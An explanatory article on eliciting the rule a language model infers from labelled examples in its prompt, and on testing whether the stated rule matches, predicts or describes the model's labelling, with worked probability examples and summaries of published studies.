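# Asking language models to state the rule behind labelled examples, and testing whether they use it

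## What it means to ask a model for the rule behind labelled examples

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, having learned to do so from a very large body of writing. The text a user supplies is the prompt. If a prompt contains a few inputs with their correct answers, followed by an input without one, a capable model will usually give an answer that fits the pattern. It can also state the pattern in words if asked. Asking for the rule seems an easy way to find out what the model is doing, because a person can easily check a rule in plain English. It is harder to establish whether the stated rule describes what the model is doing.

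Suppose someone takes the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" and uses it to label six strings of five words.

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| river lizard stone music paper | True |
| garden winter copper train milk | False |
| lizard engine cloud seven bread | True |
| window soldier apple quiet north | False |
| candle bridge doctor salt lizard | True |
| forest pencil iron summer glass | False |

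A prompt that asks for a label opens by explaining that inputs matching a simple pattern are labelled True and all others False. It then lists six labelled strings and ends with a new one, such as "market orange lizard table song", and a blank for its label. The model writes "True". A prompt that asks for the rule has the same opening and six strings but ends with the question "What is the most likely pattern being used to label the inputs above?" The model writes that the input contains the word "lizard". The rule and the wording of the question come from *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024). *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used examples in both kinds of prompt, with tasks such as making a sentence more formal.

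A labelled example is an input shown with its correct label. The intended rule is the one the experimenter used to produce the labels, and the stated rule is the one the model gives in words. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so whatever the model gets from the examples lasts only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on examples, and it does change the weights. A fine-tuned model may keep labelling by a rule when the prompt contains no examples, so it has none to reread if a user asks for the rule. With in-context learning, the model can reread the examples. This makes the question easier to answer, but the answer is harder to interpret because the model may be working out a rule from the examples when asked, rather than reporting the one it used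 to label.

The model also processes the two prompts in separate runs. When it states the rule, it has typically not labelled anything in that run, and nothing carries over from the labelling run except the text that both prompts share.

### Why people ask for the rule

The simplest reason to ask is to find out what a model has picked up. Six strings can fit many patterns, and someone about to give the model ten thousand documents would like to know in advance which one it will apply. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves consistently, counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside person or piece of code predict how the model will respond to related inputs. Its example is a model that states "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That is a bad policy, but the statement, if true, would still help an auditor because it shows which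 harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will let through.

Another reason to ask for the rule is to catch a model relying on an accidental feature of the data. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this figure alone does not show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. To find out, they edited such patterns out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. Nine of ten candidate patterns passed this test in BERT, a text classifier from 2018, but only six did in RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs. So when a model reads the data and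 reports a suspicious pattern, the pattern may be in the data even though the model does not rely on it.

Some people want the rule only as a description of the data and have no interest in how the model would label new examples. Social scientists give a language model samples of labelled text, such as speeches by members of two parties or transcripts of good and bad mathematics lessons, and ask it to propose differences between the groups in plain language. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, warn that a proposed difference can separate the groups well and still mislead. For instance, talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party in American politics because public land is unevenly spread across the states, even though parks are not in themselves a partisan subject. They propose comparing speakers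 within the same policy area or period.

### Three questions about a stated rule

A stated rule can be right in three separate senses. It can match the intended rule, predict the labels that the model gives to new inputs, or describe the internal computation that produces those labels. The political scientist needs the rule to be right about the speeches, which is the first sense. The auditor needs it to be right about the model, which could mean either of the other two.

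A stated rule has behavioural faithfulness if it predicts the model's labels, and process faithfulness if it describes the computation that produces them. The literature tends to call both "faithfulness", so two papers that report on it may have measured different things. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is accuracy to the model's underlying reasoning process. Sherburn and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new inputs.

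A model can state the correct rule for the lizard strings but use a different rule to label them. For example, it might state the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" but label a string True whenever it names any animal. The two rules agree on the six examples because the lizards are the only animals there. Given "hammer cloud tortoise violin seven", the model would answer True, although its stated rule gives False. An input on which two candidate rules give different labels, such as this one, is a diagnostic input. Without one, the mismatch would go undetected.

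Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, found that a model that takes both images and text could state a rule without following it. They built seven sets of test images, each with a different kind of conflict between objects. In one set, every image placed one object above another, and the model had to choose a single name for the image from a list. It first saw five solved examples, all answered with the top object or all with the bottom one. When the researchers replaced the test image with a request to describe the examples and state the general rule, Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, named the top-or-bottom rule in most of its replies. But when it had to name a test image, it rarely chose the top object, whichever rule the examples followed. It chose the bottom object 92.5 per cent of the time after bottom-object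 examples, and the top object only 8.4 per cent of the time after top-object examples. With no examples, it chose the top object 69.1 per cent of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, the request revealed that a rule existed, so the model may have worked it out only when asked for it. That would explain why it could state the rule but didn't apply it, but a user who relied on the correct rule to predict its answers after top-object examples would still have been wrong about nine times in ten.

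A stated rule can be wrong and still predict the model's labels perfectly. If the model that labels by animals states "the input names an animal", it has misunderstood the rule the experimenter intended, and its statement would be scored as incorrect. But anyone who relied on that statement could predict the model's answer to the tortoise string, which makes this the better of the two failures for an audit.

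A stated rule can also be correct and predict every label, yet misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a model compares each new string with the six examples and copies the label of the closest one, and that having or lacking the word "lizard" counts for more in this comparison than all other resemblances combined. The intended rule, "contains the word 'lizard'", will then predict every label, even though the model is copying labels from the closest examples rather than applying a general rule.

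The best-known example of this kind is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, since superseded, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which one carries the 1. That method is correct and gives the same result, but it isn't the one the tracing found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such guidance. The company also says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the evidence that the parallel paths exist is stronger than the evidence that the model does nothing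 resembling carrying.

The three properties are partly dependent on one another. A complete description of the process would predict every label, so a stated rule that fails to predict them is at most a partial description. If a model's labels agree with the intended rule on every input, a correct stated rule will also predict them, so careful experimenters check how well a model labels before giving its stated rule any credit. Models that apply rules better also tend to state them better, but the relationship is loose. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games that test whether players can work out rules, compared how well models put the rules into words with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation over 48 pairings of model and task was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement; for human players it was 0.85. Some of the models' success may have come from retrieving examples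 they had already seen rather than from using a rule.

### Why a correct rule is not enough

A model can label flawlessly and state the right rule without having examined how it labels. The six strings are in the prompt, and the most likely English description of them is that the True ones contain "lizard". The model could write that sentence from the strings alone, without drawing on whatever produces its labels. A person who had never seen the model at work could write it too. Sherburn and colleagues note that success at their own test is necessary but not sufficient for self-explanation, because the stated rule may be the most probable continuation given the text the model trained on.

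The "necessary" half of that claim holds only where the model's labels closely follow the intended rule, on both familiar inputs and out-of-distribution ones (kinds of input absent from the examples). The model that labels by animals and says so has explained itself well, even though it states the wrong rule. Sherburn and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting any rule that describes the model's labels over a wide range of inputs.

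A model may state the correct rule without the labelling process having influenced its statement. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) distinguishes accuracy from what he calls grounding. A model's description of an internal state is grounded only if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. For example, a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its architecture. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports with a relevant causal connection to the internal states and processes they report.

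Suppose a researcher could alter the model in the lizard case so that it labelled by animals, without changing the six strings. The model's statement of the rule would change with the labels if it were grounded, but not if it came only from reading the strings.

### Black-box and white-box evidence

That experiment requires access to the model's internals, but much of the research is done without it. Black-box evidence consists only of outputs, which the researcher collects while varying the prompt. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. A researcher with white-box access can also intervene, for example by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which outputs change. Anyone who can query a model can collect black-box evidence about it, but the internal values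 of the leading commercial models are mostly available only to the companies that make them.

A single output can refute a stated rule, as the tortoise string does, but even a perfect record cannot fully confirm one. In an example from Sherburn and colleagues, a model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" might instead be following "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". No tester is likely to try "zyrpluk", because it is a made-up word.

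Researchers disagree about how much a model's outputs can reveal about the process that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which edit the input and observe the output measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations agree. They consider this agreement necessary for process faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computations behind an answer and its explanation might not even share parameters. They also ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different verdicts on the same models and data, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that an edit which changes the model's output does reveal something about its reasoning, namely that it depends on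 the edited part in that context.

If deleting "lizard" flips the label, the model depends on that word, whatever happens inside. But it could depend on the word either because it tests for it or because it looks up the most similar labelled example, and if two models give the same label to every string, no edit to the input will distinguish them. Examining their internals might, but this can also mislead. *The Probabilities Also Matter* describes a method for reading a model's knowledge from its activations that was later found to often pick out features unrelated to knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats every current measure of process faithfulness as a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, and regards validating these measures as an open problem.

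*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) used prompts whose examples imply a rule without stating it, and applied white-box methods to measure where in the prompt the inferred rule causally affected the model's decision. The model inferred the rule from relations across the examples, and the rule's direct contribution to the decision came mostly from the positions of the labels. These measurements were taken while the model was labelling. Tracing a stated rule to the same source would require matching measurements while the model is stating the rule.

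## Choosing a rule and examples that pin it down

A stated rule is hard to score if the examples fit several rules equally well. Honovich and colleagues illustrate this with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words containing the letter t or to list the three-letter words. Either answer describes the example correctly, but a scorer who had only the first task in mind would mark the second wrong. Adding the input "The table is red" would distinguish the two tasks, because the first gives "The, table" and the second gives "The, red".

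Strictly speaking, examples always underdetermine a rule, meaning that more than one rule fits all of them. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, cite Wittgenstein and Quine for the point that a finite set of examples can support infinitely many rules. In practice, people and models consider only a few of these. Five examples were usually enough in a study by Honovich and colleagues, where at least four out of five people who saw five examples described the task correctly for 23 of the 24 tasks.

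That agreement shows that people find the same rule natural, but the examples may still fit other rules. InstructGPT, the best model in that 2022 study, described the task of making nouns plural as "Add 's' to the end of each word." This rule works for "cat" but fails for "child", so a list of regular nouns like "cat" would not expose the error.

### Two rules for 27 objects

With a small set of objects, one can count exactly how often examples fail to separate two rules. For example, combining three sizes (small, medium, large), three colours (blue, green, yellow) and three shapes (circle, triangle, rectangle) gives 27 objects. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on such objects in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapting an experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". One of the rules was "if it is a circle,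 it is blue". This rule restricts only circles, so every triangle and rectangle counts as True. A simpler rival is "it is not a circle".

| Objects | Number | "If it is a circle, it is blue" | "It is not a circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and rectangles | 18 | True | True |
| Green and yellow circles | 6 | False | False |
| Blue circles | 3 | True | False |

The two rules give different labels only to the three blue circles. A long list of randomly chosen examples may contain no blue circles, and both rules will then fit it.

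To find the chance of this, let d be the share of inputs on which the two rules give different labels. One random example fails to separate them with probability 1 − d. If the experimenter draws with replacement, so that the same object can come up twice, the draws are independent and the probabilities multiply. The chance that n examples all fail to separate the rules is therefore

(1 − d)^n

Here d is 3/27, or 1/9. The chance of failure is 55 per cent with 5 examples, 15 per cent with 16 and 2 per cent with 32. Spangher and colleagues use the same reasoning when they assume that the chance of examples supporting a false rule falls exponentially, provided the two rules sometimes disagree.

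The formula covers one rival rule, but there are usually many. If m rivals each differ from the intended rule on at least a share d of inputs, the chance that at least one fits all n examples is at most m(1 − d)^n. With 100 rivals and d = 1/9, this bound is uninformative at 32 examples because it exceeds 1, but it falls to about 5 per cent at 64.

With text, d can be tiny. If one random string in a thousand names an animal but no lizard, 32 random examples will fail to separate "contains the word 'lizard'" from "names an animal" 97 per cent of the time. A single string that mentions a tortoise and is labelled False would separate them. It is much better to choose such diagnostic inputs deliberately than to rely on random sampling, and Sherburn and colleagues even built adversarial inputs for their tests.

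Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, measured how much this choice affects a model's accuracy. They showed a large version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, pairs of a country and a sport, and asked for the sport that went with a new country. Some pairs were ambiguous, fitting several plausible rules, while others identified one. The model was right 20.2 per cent of the time with eight ambiguous examples and 60.2 per cent with eight identifying ones. Eight ambiguous examples helped no more than two, with which the model was right 26.5 per cent of the time.

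The two sets of countries may have differed in other ways, so Tong and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with arithmetic. They trained small networks to identify whether addition, subtraction or multiplication had produced a set of examples. The pair (0, 0) with the answer 0 fits all three operations, so repeating it doesn't help to tell them apart. When every example distinguished the three operations, the error fell to 1.4 per cent after 16 examples. When only a quarter of the examples did so on average, the error was still 4.8 per cent after 64.

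Even a prompt that contains diagnostic inputs may not be enough. When the true rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4's final rule was "rectangle or triangle", which for these objects means "not a circle". It had seen roughly 70 labelled objects by then, and its rule fitted 93 per cent of them. The other 7 per cent, about five objects, must have been blue circles, which contradicted its rule. A statistical model that Loo and colleagues used for comparison settled on the same wrong rule, but that model allows for a few labels that don't follow the rule, so it can favour a short rule with some exceptions. GPT-4 may have done something similar or overlooked the exceptions. Stating in the prompt that every label is correct can discourage a model from accepting a rule with exceptions.

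### Choosing the rule

Whether a set of examples is sufficient depends on which rules are allowed. The 27 objects can be labelled in 2^27 ways, or about 134 million. Sixteen different examples still leave 2,048 of these possible, and only labelling all 27 objects would leave one. An experimenter therefore has to specify a family of rules before claiming that the examples determine the rule.

Suppose the family contains only rules that depend on whether an object is a circle and whether it is blue. These two features give four kinds of object, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. Four examples are enough to identify the rule "If it is a circle, it is blue": a small blue circle (True), a small green circle (False), a small blue triangle (True) and a small green triangle (True). But a model's answer may fall outside the family. "If it is green, it is a triangle" fits the same four examples,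 because they include no yellow objects and no rectangles. Varying the features that are not supposed to matter helps rule out such alternatives.

The family of rules also affects how difficult the task is. In 34 of the rules used by Loo and colleagues, the label depended only on an object's own features, and GPT-4's final statement fitted every label for 44.1 per cent of them. The other 78 rules compared an object with the rest of its group, as in "the only medium-sized object in its set", and GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule for any of these. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring could also miss small errors, because it counted any rule that fitted all the labels as equivalent to the true one. By the formula above, 75 random examples would fail to reveal an error about a single object out of 27 about 6 per cent of the time.

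Some rules may be hard for models to put into words. Spangher and colleagues had one model label texts according to a written instruction and another try to reconstruct the instruction from the labels. The second model reconstructed concepts well when they depended on a local pattern, such as a joke ending with a surprise, but it did less well on others, such as "comic voice". The trend across models of different sizes suggested that larger ones would not fully close the gap. A model that fails to state a rule like "comic voice" may still be applying it when it labels.

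### Choosing the examples

An input that narrowly fails the rule, called a near miss, is more informative than one that fails by a wide margin. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, credit the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how machines learn concepts. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then picked the answer that the first copy favoured most relative to the second. Accuracy was 66 per cent with the first copy alone. It rose to about 70 per cent when the wrong answers were unrelated text, and to 81 per cent when they were plausible alternatives to the right answer. Because the models were fine-tuned on factual questions, these results support using near misses in a prompt only by analogy.

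Near misses labelled False rule out rival rules that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. The tortoise string, for example, refutes "Names an animal", which is too broad a version of the lizard rule. The rival "It is not a circle" is too narrow, since it is True of only 18 of the 21 objects that satisfy the intended rule, but all six False objects are False under both rules. Only an unusual positive, the blue circle, separates the two rules, and an experimenter who concentrated on near misses would leave it out.

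The balance of labels also matters. Because 21 of the 27 objects are True, a model that always answers True will be right 78 per cent of the time without having found any rule. The human experiment these objects come from had a milder version of this problem. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that people averaged 78 per cent across all the experiment's rules, while always answering "no" would have scored 56 per cent. The usual remedy is to show equal numbers of True and False examples.

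Balancing the labels, however, makes it more likely that the examples include no blue circles. In a balanced set of 16, eight examples come from the 21 True objects, three of which are blue circles. The chance that none of the eight is a blue circle is (6/7)^8, or 29 per cent, almost twice the chance for 16 examples drawn from all the objects. The extra False examples are all green or yellow circles, which can't separate the two rules. An experimenter who balances the labels should therefore put the blue circles in by hand.

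Before testing, some experimenters write down a condition that the examples must meet. In one of the *HERO'S JOURNEY* games, by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it and its role determines the colour. If a player sees only that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon and that a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one, the player can't tell whether "ranger" determines the size, the colour or neither. The condition for this game is that every class and role appears at least once and that some pairs of examples differ in only one of the two attributes. These pairs must connect all the examples, directly or through other examples. In most of the games, models did better as the examples came closer to meeting the condition, and gained little when the examples went beyond it.

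Where the possible rules are few enough to list, a program can check each one against the examples to confirm that only one fits. *HypoSpace* (2025) also uses such lists, but deliberately leaves several explanations open and measures how many of them a model can find. The models tended to repeat the same few explanations. They did the same on real genetic data, where more than 100 explanations fitted the observations. So when a model offers one rule and mentions no alternatives, that is little evidence that no other rule fits.

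### Learning from examples and being told the rule

More examples help to rule out competing rules, but a model may still fail to find the one that remains. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues tried to tell these problems apart with a test called *MATHEMAGIC* (October 2025). They took sums from a collection of school mathematics problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for instance by making + mean multiplication, reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to each result. Models either had to infer the change from up to 512 worked examples or were given a description of it and no examples.

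| Model | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

GPT-4o-mini did far better with one description than with 512 examples, while GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples. This difference suggests that learning from examples had already become much easier for language models by 2025. Newer models have since replaced both.

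O'Brien and colleagues also checked how often a "wrong" answer followed a different rule that fitted the same examples. They had another model turn each explanation into a short program, and gave credit if the program reproduced every example and the original model's answer. This raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. Ambiguity therefore explains most of GPT-5's apparent errors when there are very few examples, but not why GPT-4o-mini still failed more than half the time with 512.

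Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out the rule. Qwen2.5 72B, another open model in the study, converted results to a different number base correctly only 43.6 per cent of the time, even with the base stated and 512 examples. When a rule is this hard to carry out, a wrong label is poor evidence that the model has misunderstood it.

The test questions, like the examples, need to distinguish the rule from other rules. About 20 per cent of the *MATHEMAGIC* questions have the same answer under the altered rule as under ordinary arithmetic, and most of the models scored roughly 20 per cent with no examples. For the rule that rotates the digits of each number, the share is 65 per cent. Qwen2.5 72B got no better at that rule with more examples, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it was mostly giving the ordinary answer.

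### When the model already knows the rule

Ordinary arithmetic was usually the wrong rule in that test, so relying on it lowered the models' scores. When the intended rule is familiar, prior knowledge helps, and a model can label correctly while learning almost nothing from the examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) showed this by replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones, which lowered performance only slightly. The examples still showed the models what kind of text and which labels to expect, which was nearly enough for a familiar task.

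Prior knowledge also decides which rule a model uses when the examples fit more than one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one set, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant. The paper then tested the models only on inputs where the two rules gave different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. The models labelled much more often by sentiment than by topic.

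These preferences were hard to change. Across all the datasets, one of the models followed the alternative to the standard rule on 30.5 per cent of such inputs. Adding examples that fitted only the alternative raised this to 51.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. If a model already prefers the intended rule, an experimenter can easily mistake that preference for successful learning.

More recent models can rely largely on prior knowledge instead of induction. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (November 2026) showed three models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked about its grammar, for example whether numerals come before or after nouns. The models mostly recognised the language and recalled its grammar. From 16 pairs of sentences, they could name between 59 and 80 per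 cent of the 195 languages. When the researchers shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences, the accuracy of the two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, changed by at most 0.6 points with up to 128 pairs.

To block recall, the researchers replaced the letters of the unnamed language with a cipher, after which the models could identify almost none of the languages. Matching English translations then improved accuracy, which is consistent with induction, but when the researchers replaced English with other languages, the answers moved towards the grammar of whichever language the model could read. Given Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly described 74 per cent of the languages that do not put the verb last as doing so, as Japanese does, compared with 15 per cent without translations. English grammar gives the right answer on 62 per cent of the questions, so copying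 it would often have looked like working out the rule.

The researchers also tested the models on 24 languages that none of them could identify, this time without a cipher. Always giving the most common answer among the world's languages scored 74.8 per cent, and neither open model beat that. On the questions where the most common answer was wrong, both models did worse with 16 pairs of sentences than with only the language's name. Gemma 4 fell from 41.0 to 36.7 per cent and Qwen3.6 from 46.6 to 35.5. The models fell back on what is common across languages even when the sentences came from a language that was an exception. Some of these errors may have occurred because the sentences didn't contain enough evidence for every feature, which nobody had checked. Zhang and colleagues accept that their figures are therefore a lower bound.

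A model can't simply recall an invented rule, but if the rule contradicts something familiar, prior knowledge gets in the way. O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the same task. In one, the usual arithmetic signs swapped meanings, so that + could mean multiplication. In the other, capital letters stood for the operations, as in "5 A 4". With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8 per cent on the first version and 96.4 per cent on the second. The model could work out the meaning of an unfamiliar symbol from very few examples, but had difficulty setting aside a meaning it had already learned.

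## Asking for the rule and scoring the answer

After choosing the examples, the experimenter has to word a request for the rule and decide whether the model's answer is right. Current methods for both come largely from Honovich and colleagues, who in May 2022 named the task "instruction induction" and had models state the rule as an instruction.

### Instruction induction

The study covered 24 tasks. Some concern spelling or grammar, such as giving the second letter of a word or putting a sentence into the passive. Others call for knowledge or judgement, such as naming the larger of two animals or rating how similar two sentences are. For each task the researchers made 100 prompts with five examples each. Each prompt opens with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", followed by a statement that the friend wrote an output for each input, and then the five pairs. It ends with "The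 instruction was", which the model has to complete.

Two groups of people answered the same puzzle. One wrote reference instructions, and the researchers removed any that were wrong. The other, a control group, supplied the human baseline. The researchers then gave each instruction, without the examples, to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. An instruction's execution accuracy is the share of new inputs for which InstructGPT produced the correct output.

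| Author of the instructions | Similarity to the reference instructions | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| InstructGPT | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| People (control group) | 60.0 | 66.4 |

GPT-3 mostly did not attempt the task, and often completed the sentence with text such as "The friend's output was:". Three smaller versions of InstructGPT all scored below 9 on execution accuracy, so in 2022 the ability required both a large model and training to follow instructions. These models are long superseded, but size continued to matter. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategy-Induct* that small models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, still struggled to derive useful instructions.

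InstructGPT could do some tasks that it couldn't describe. With five examples in the prompt, it correctly put every new sentence into the passive. Yet 98 per cent of the instructions it wrote for that task were only to reverse the subject and object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". It gave the right antonym 83 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of its instructions for antonyms were "Reverse the input", and the model that followed them reversed the letters. Conversely, InstructGPT accurately described the task of rating sentence similarity, but gave the correct rating only 15 per cent of the time when it worked from examples.

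### Wording the request

A model may fail to state a rule under one wording and succeed under another. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) compared several templates in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. One of them said that a "Professor Smith" had been given instructions, and left a blank for those instructions before the examples. One template produced no good instructions for picking the animals out of a list of words, while another produced better ones than the "friend" wording. A single failed request is therefore weak evidence that a model can't state the rule.

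The request can leave the answer open or offer a choice of rules. Multiple choice is easy to score, but it tests whether a model recognises a rule, which is easier than producing one. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model can also check each option against the examples and keep the one that fits. The choice of wrong options can also hide a mistake. Suppose the intended rule for the 27 objects of different sizes, colours and shapes is again "if it is a circle, it is blue", and a model has inferred "it is not a circle". If the options don't include that rule, the model may choose the intended one as the closest available.

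When answers are open-ended, experimenters often restrict their form. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) has models work out the rules of a game from a transcript. Its prompt requires a line beginning "Induced Rule:" and forbids phrases such as "it might be". These restrictions give a scoring program one definite rule to score, but they also remove the most obvious sign that a model was undecided between two rules.

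A stricter request may also change the quality of the rule. In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models from the open Qwen3 family write a general strategy from three examples, which another Qwen3 model then applied to new questions. The second model answered 20.9 per cent of questions correctly when the request specified fields and a format, compared with 17.0 per cent when the request was looser. But only 23 per cent of the strategies from the stricter request passed the automatic format check, compared with 57 per cent from the looser one. Keeping only the strategies that passed would therefore have favoured those from the looser request, which were less useful.

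Experimenters also choose whether to ask for the rule before or after a label. Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule and then label the next group of objects in the same reply, which changed its labels somewhat. A model that has just written a rule can read it while labelling, so we should expect some agreement between the two. If the label comes first, the model can fit the rule to the label. Loo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave plausible justifications for whatever answer they had been prompted to choose. Asking for the rule in a separate conversation, as Honovich and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

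Asking for the rule repeatedly gives more information than asking once. Loo and colleagues asked for a new rule after each group of objects, which gave them 25 statements for every intended rule and a record of how the stated rule developed. An experimenter can also keep the examples fixed and sample many answers. Zhou and colleagues sampled 250 instructions from InstructGPT for making nouns plural, and all of them worked reasonably well. For the harder task of finding the word that starts with a given letter, half of the instructions were off topic.

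Taking many samples also makes it easier to get a right answer by luck. A model that states the right rule 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of stating it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If the best of 50 answers is right, the model can produce the rule, but a user who asks once will probably get something else.

### Ways of scoring the answer

One can work out how any stated rule labels all 27 objects, and so compare scoring methods exactly. The table compares four answers with the intended rule, "if it is a circle, it is blue".

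| Stated rule | Objects with the correct label | Equivalent to the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "It is blue, a triangle or a rectangle" | 27 (100%) | Yes |
| "It is not a circle" | 24 (89%) | No |
| "Every object counts" | 21 (78%) | No |
| "If it is blue, it is a circle" | 15 (56%) | No |

Text similarity compares the wording of the stated rule with a reference. Honovich and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word as numbers that reflect its meaning in context, then scores how closely the words of the two texts match. They compared each instruction with all the human references and kept the best match. However, similar words can express different rules. "If it is blue, it is a circle" uses exactly the words of the intended rule but is the worst answer in the table, while the one correct answer is worded quite differently. GPT-3 also often wrote "Write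 an output for every input", which has no content but resembles a real instruction closely enough to raise its BERTScore.

Execution accuracy avoids comparing words by testing what happens when a model follows the rule. For a stated rule r and N test inputs, it is

EA(r) = (1/N) Σ s(M(r, xₙ), yₙ)

where the sum runs over the test inputs, xₙ is an input and yₙ its correct output. M is the executor, the model that receives the rule and the input without the examples, and M(r, xₙ) is its output. The function s gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, although some tasks allow partial credit.

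The rule "it is not a circle" is wrong, but it scores 24/27, or 89 per cent, on the full set of objects if the executor makes no mistakes. As with the examples, a small random test may include no blue circles, and the wrong rule then scores 100 per cent. Balancing the test between True and False objects raises the rule's expected score to 93 per cent, because all of its errors are on True objects. It scores zero on the blue circles alone, so it makes sense to report accuracy on diagnostic inputs separately.

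The executor's mistakes complicate the comparison. If it makes random errors on 10 per cent of inputs whatever the rule, the correct rule scores 90 per cent, almost the same as the wrong rule scores with a perfect executor. Honovich and colleagues therefore also ran the verified human instructions through their executor, which gave an approximate ceiling for each task.

Translating the stated rule into a program removes the executor's mistakes, because a program applies the rule the same way every time. Loo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 draft Python code for each rule that GPT-4 stated. They reviewed by hand all the translations of rules about an object's own features, and a sample of the rest. This method can show that an awkwardly worded rule is correct. For example, GPT-4 answered "blue or (green and not circle) or yellow (rectangle or triangle)", which for these objects is equivalent to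 "if it is a circle, it is blue". It gave this answer after a different list of examples from the one that led it to "rectangle or triangle".

Translating a stated rule into a program can go wrong where the English is ambiguous. When the intended rule was "circle or blue", GPT-4 answered "blue or (yellow or green circle)". Loo and colleagues counted this as correct, which it is if "yellow" describes only circles. If it means any yellow object, the rule misclassifies six of the 27 objects. A translating model may also silently correct a bad rule, particularly if it can see the examples, so it should receive only the stated rule. Some rules, such as "comic voice", are hard to turn into a program.

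Experimenters can also run the program on the original examples, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their tests with altered arithmetic. This separates wrong rules that fit the examples from those that don't. Execution accuracy on new inputs would count both as errors.

When rules can't be written as programs, experimenters can ask another model whether the stated and intended rules mean the same thing. This judge costs little to run and can accept paraphrases that text similarity would penalise. But the comparison requires working out what each rule implies, and the judge may accept "it is not a circle" as close enough or miss that GPT-4's long answer is equivalent to the short one. It makes sense to test the judge on pairs of rules whose relation is known, including near misses.

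Human raters can also score the descriptions, but more slowly. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) had four doctoral students in machine learning compare generated descriptions with correct ones and rate how "interpretable and accurate" each was from 1 to 5. A single rating for both qualities can't distinguish a clear but false description from a true but clumsy one. The researchers also used a keyword check, which counted a description of addition as correct if it contained "add", "sum" or a plus sign. The check is reproducible, but it would accept a wrong rule such as "add the inputs and double the result".

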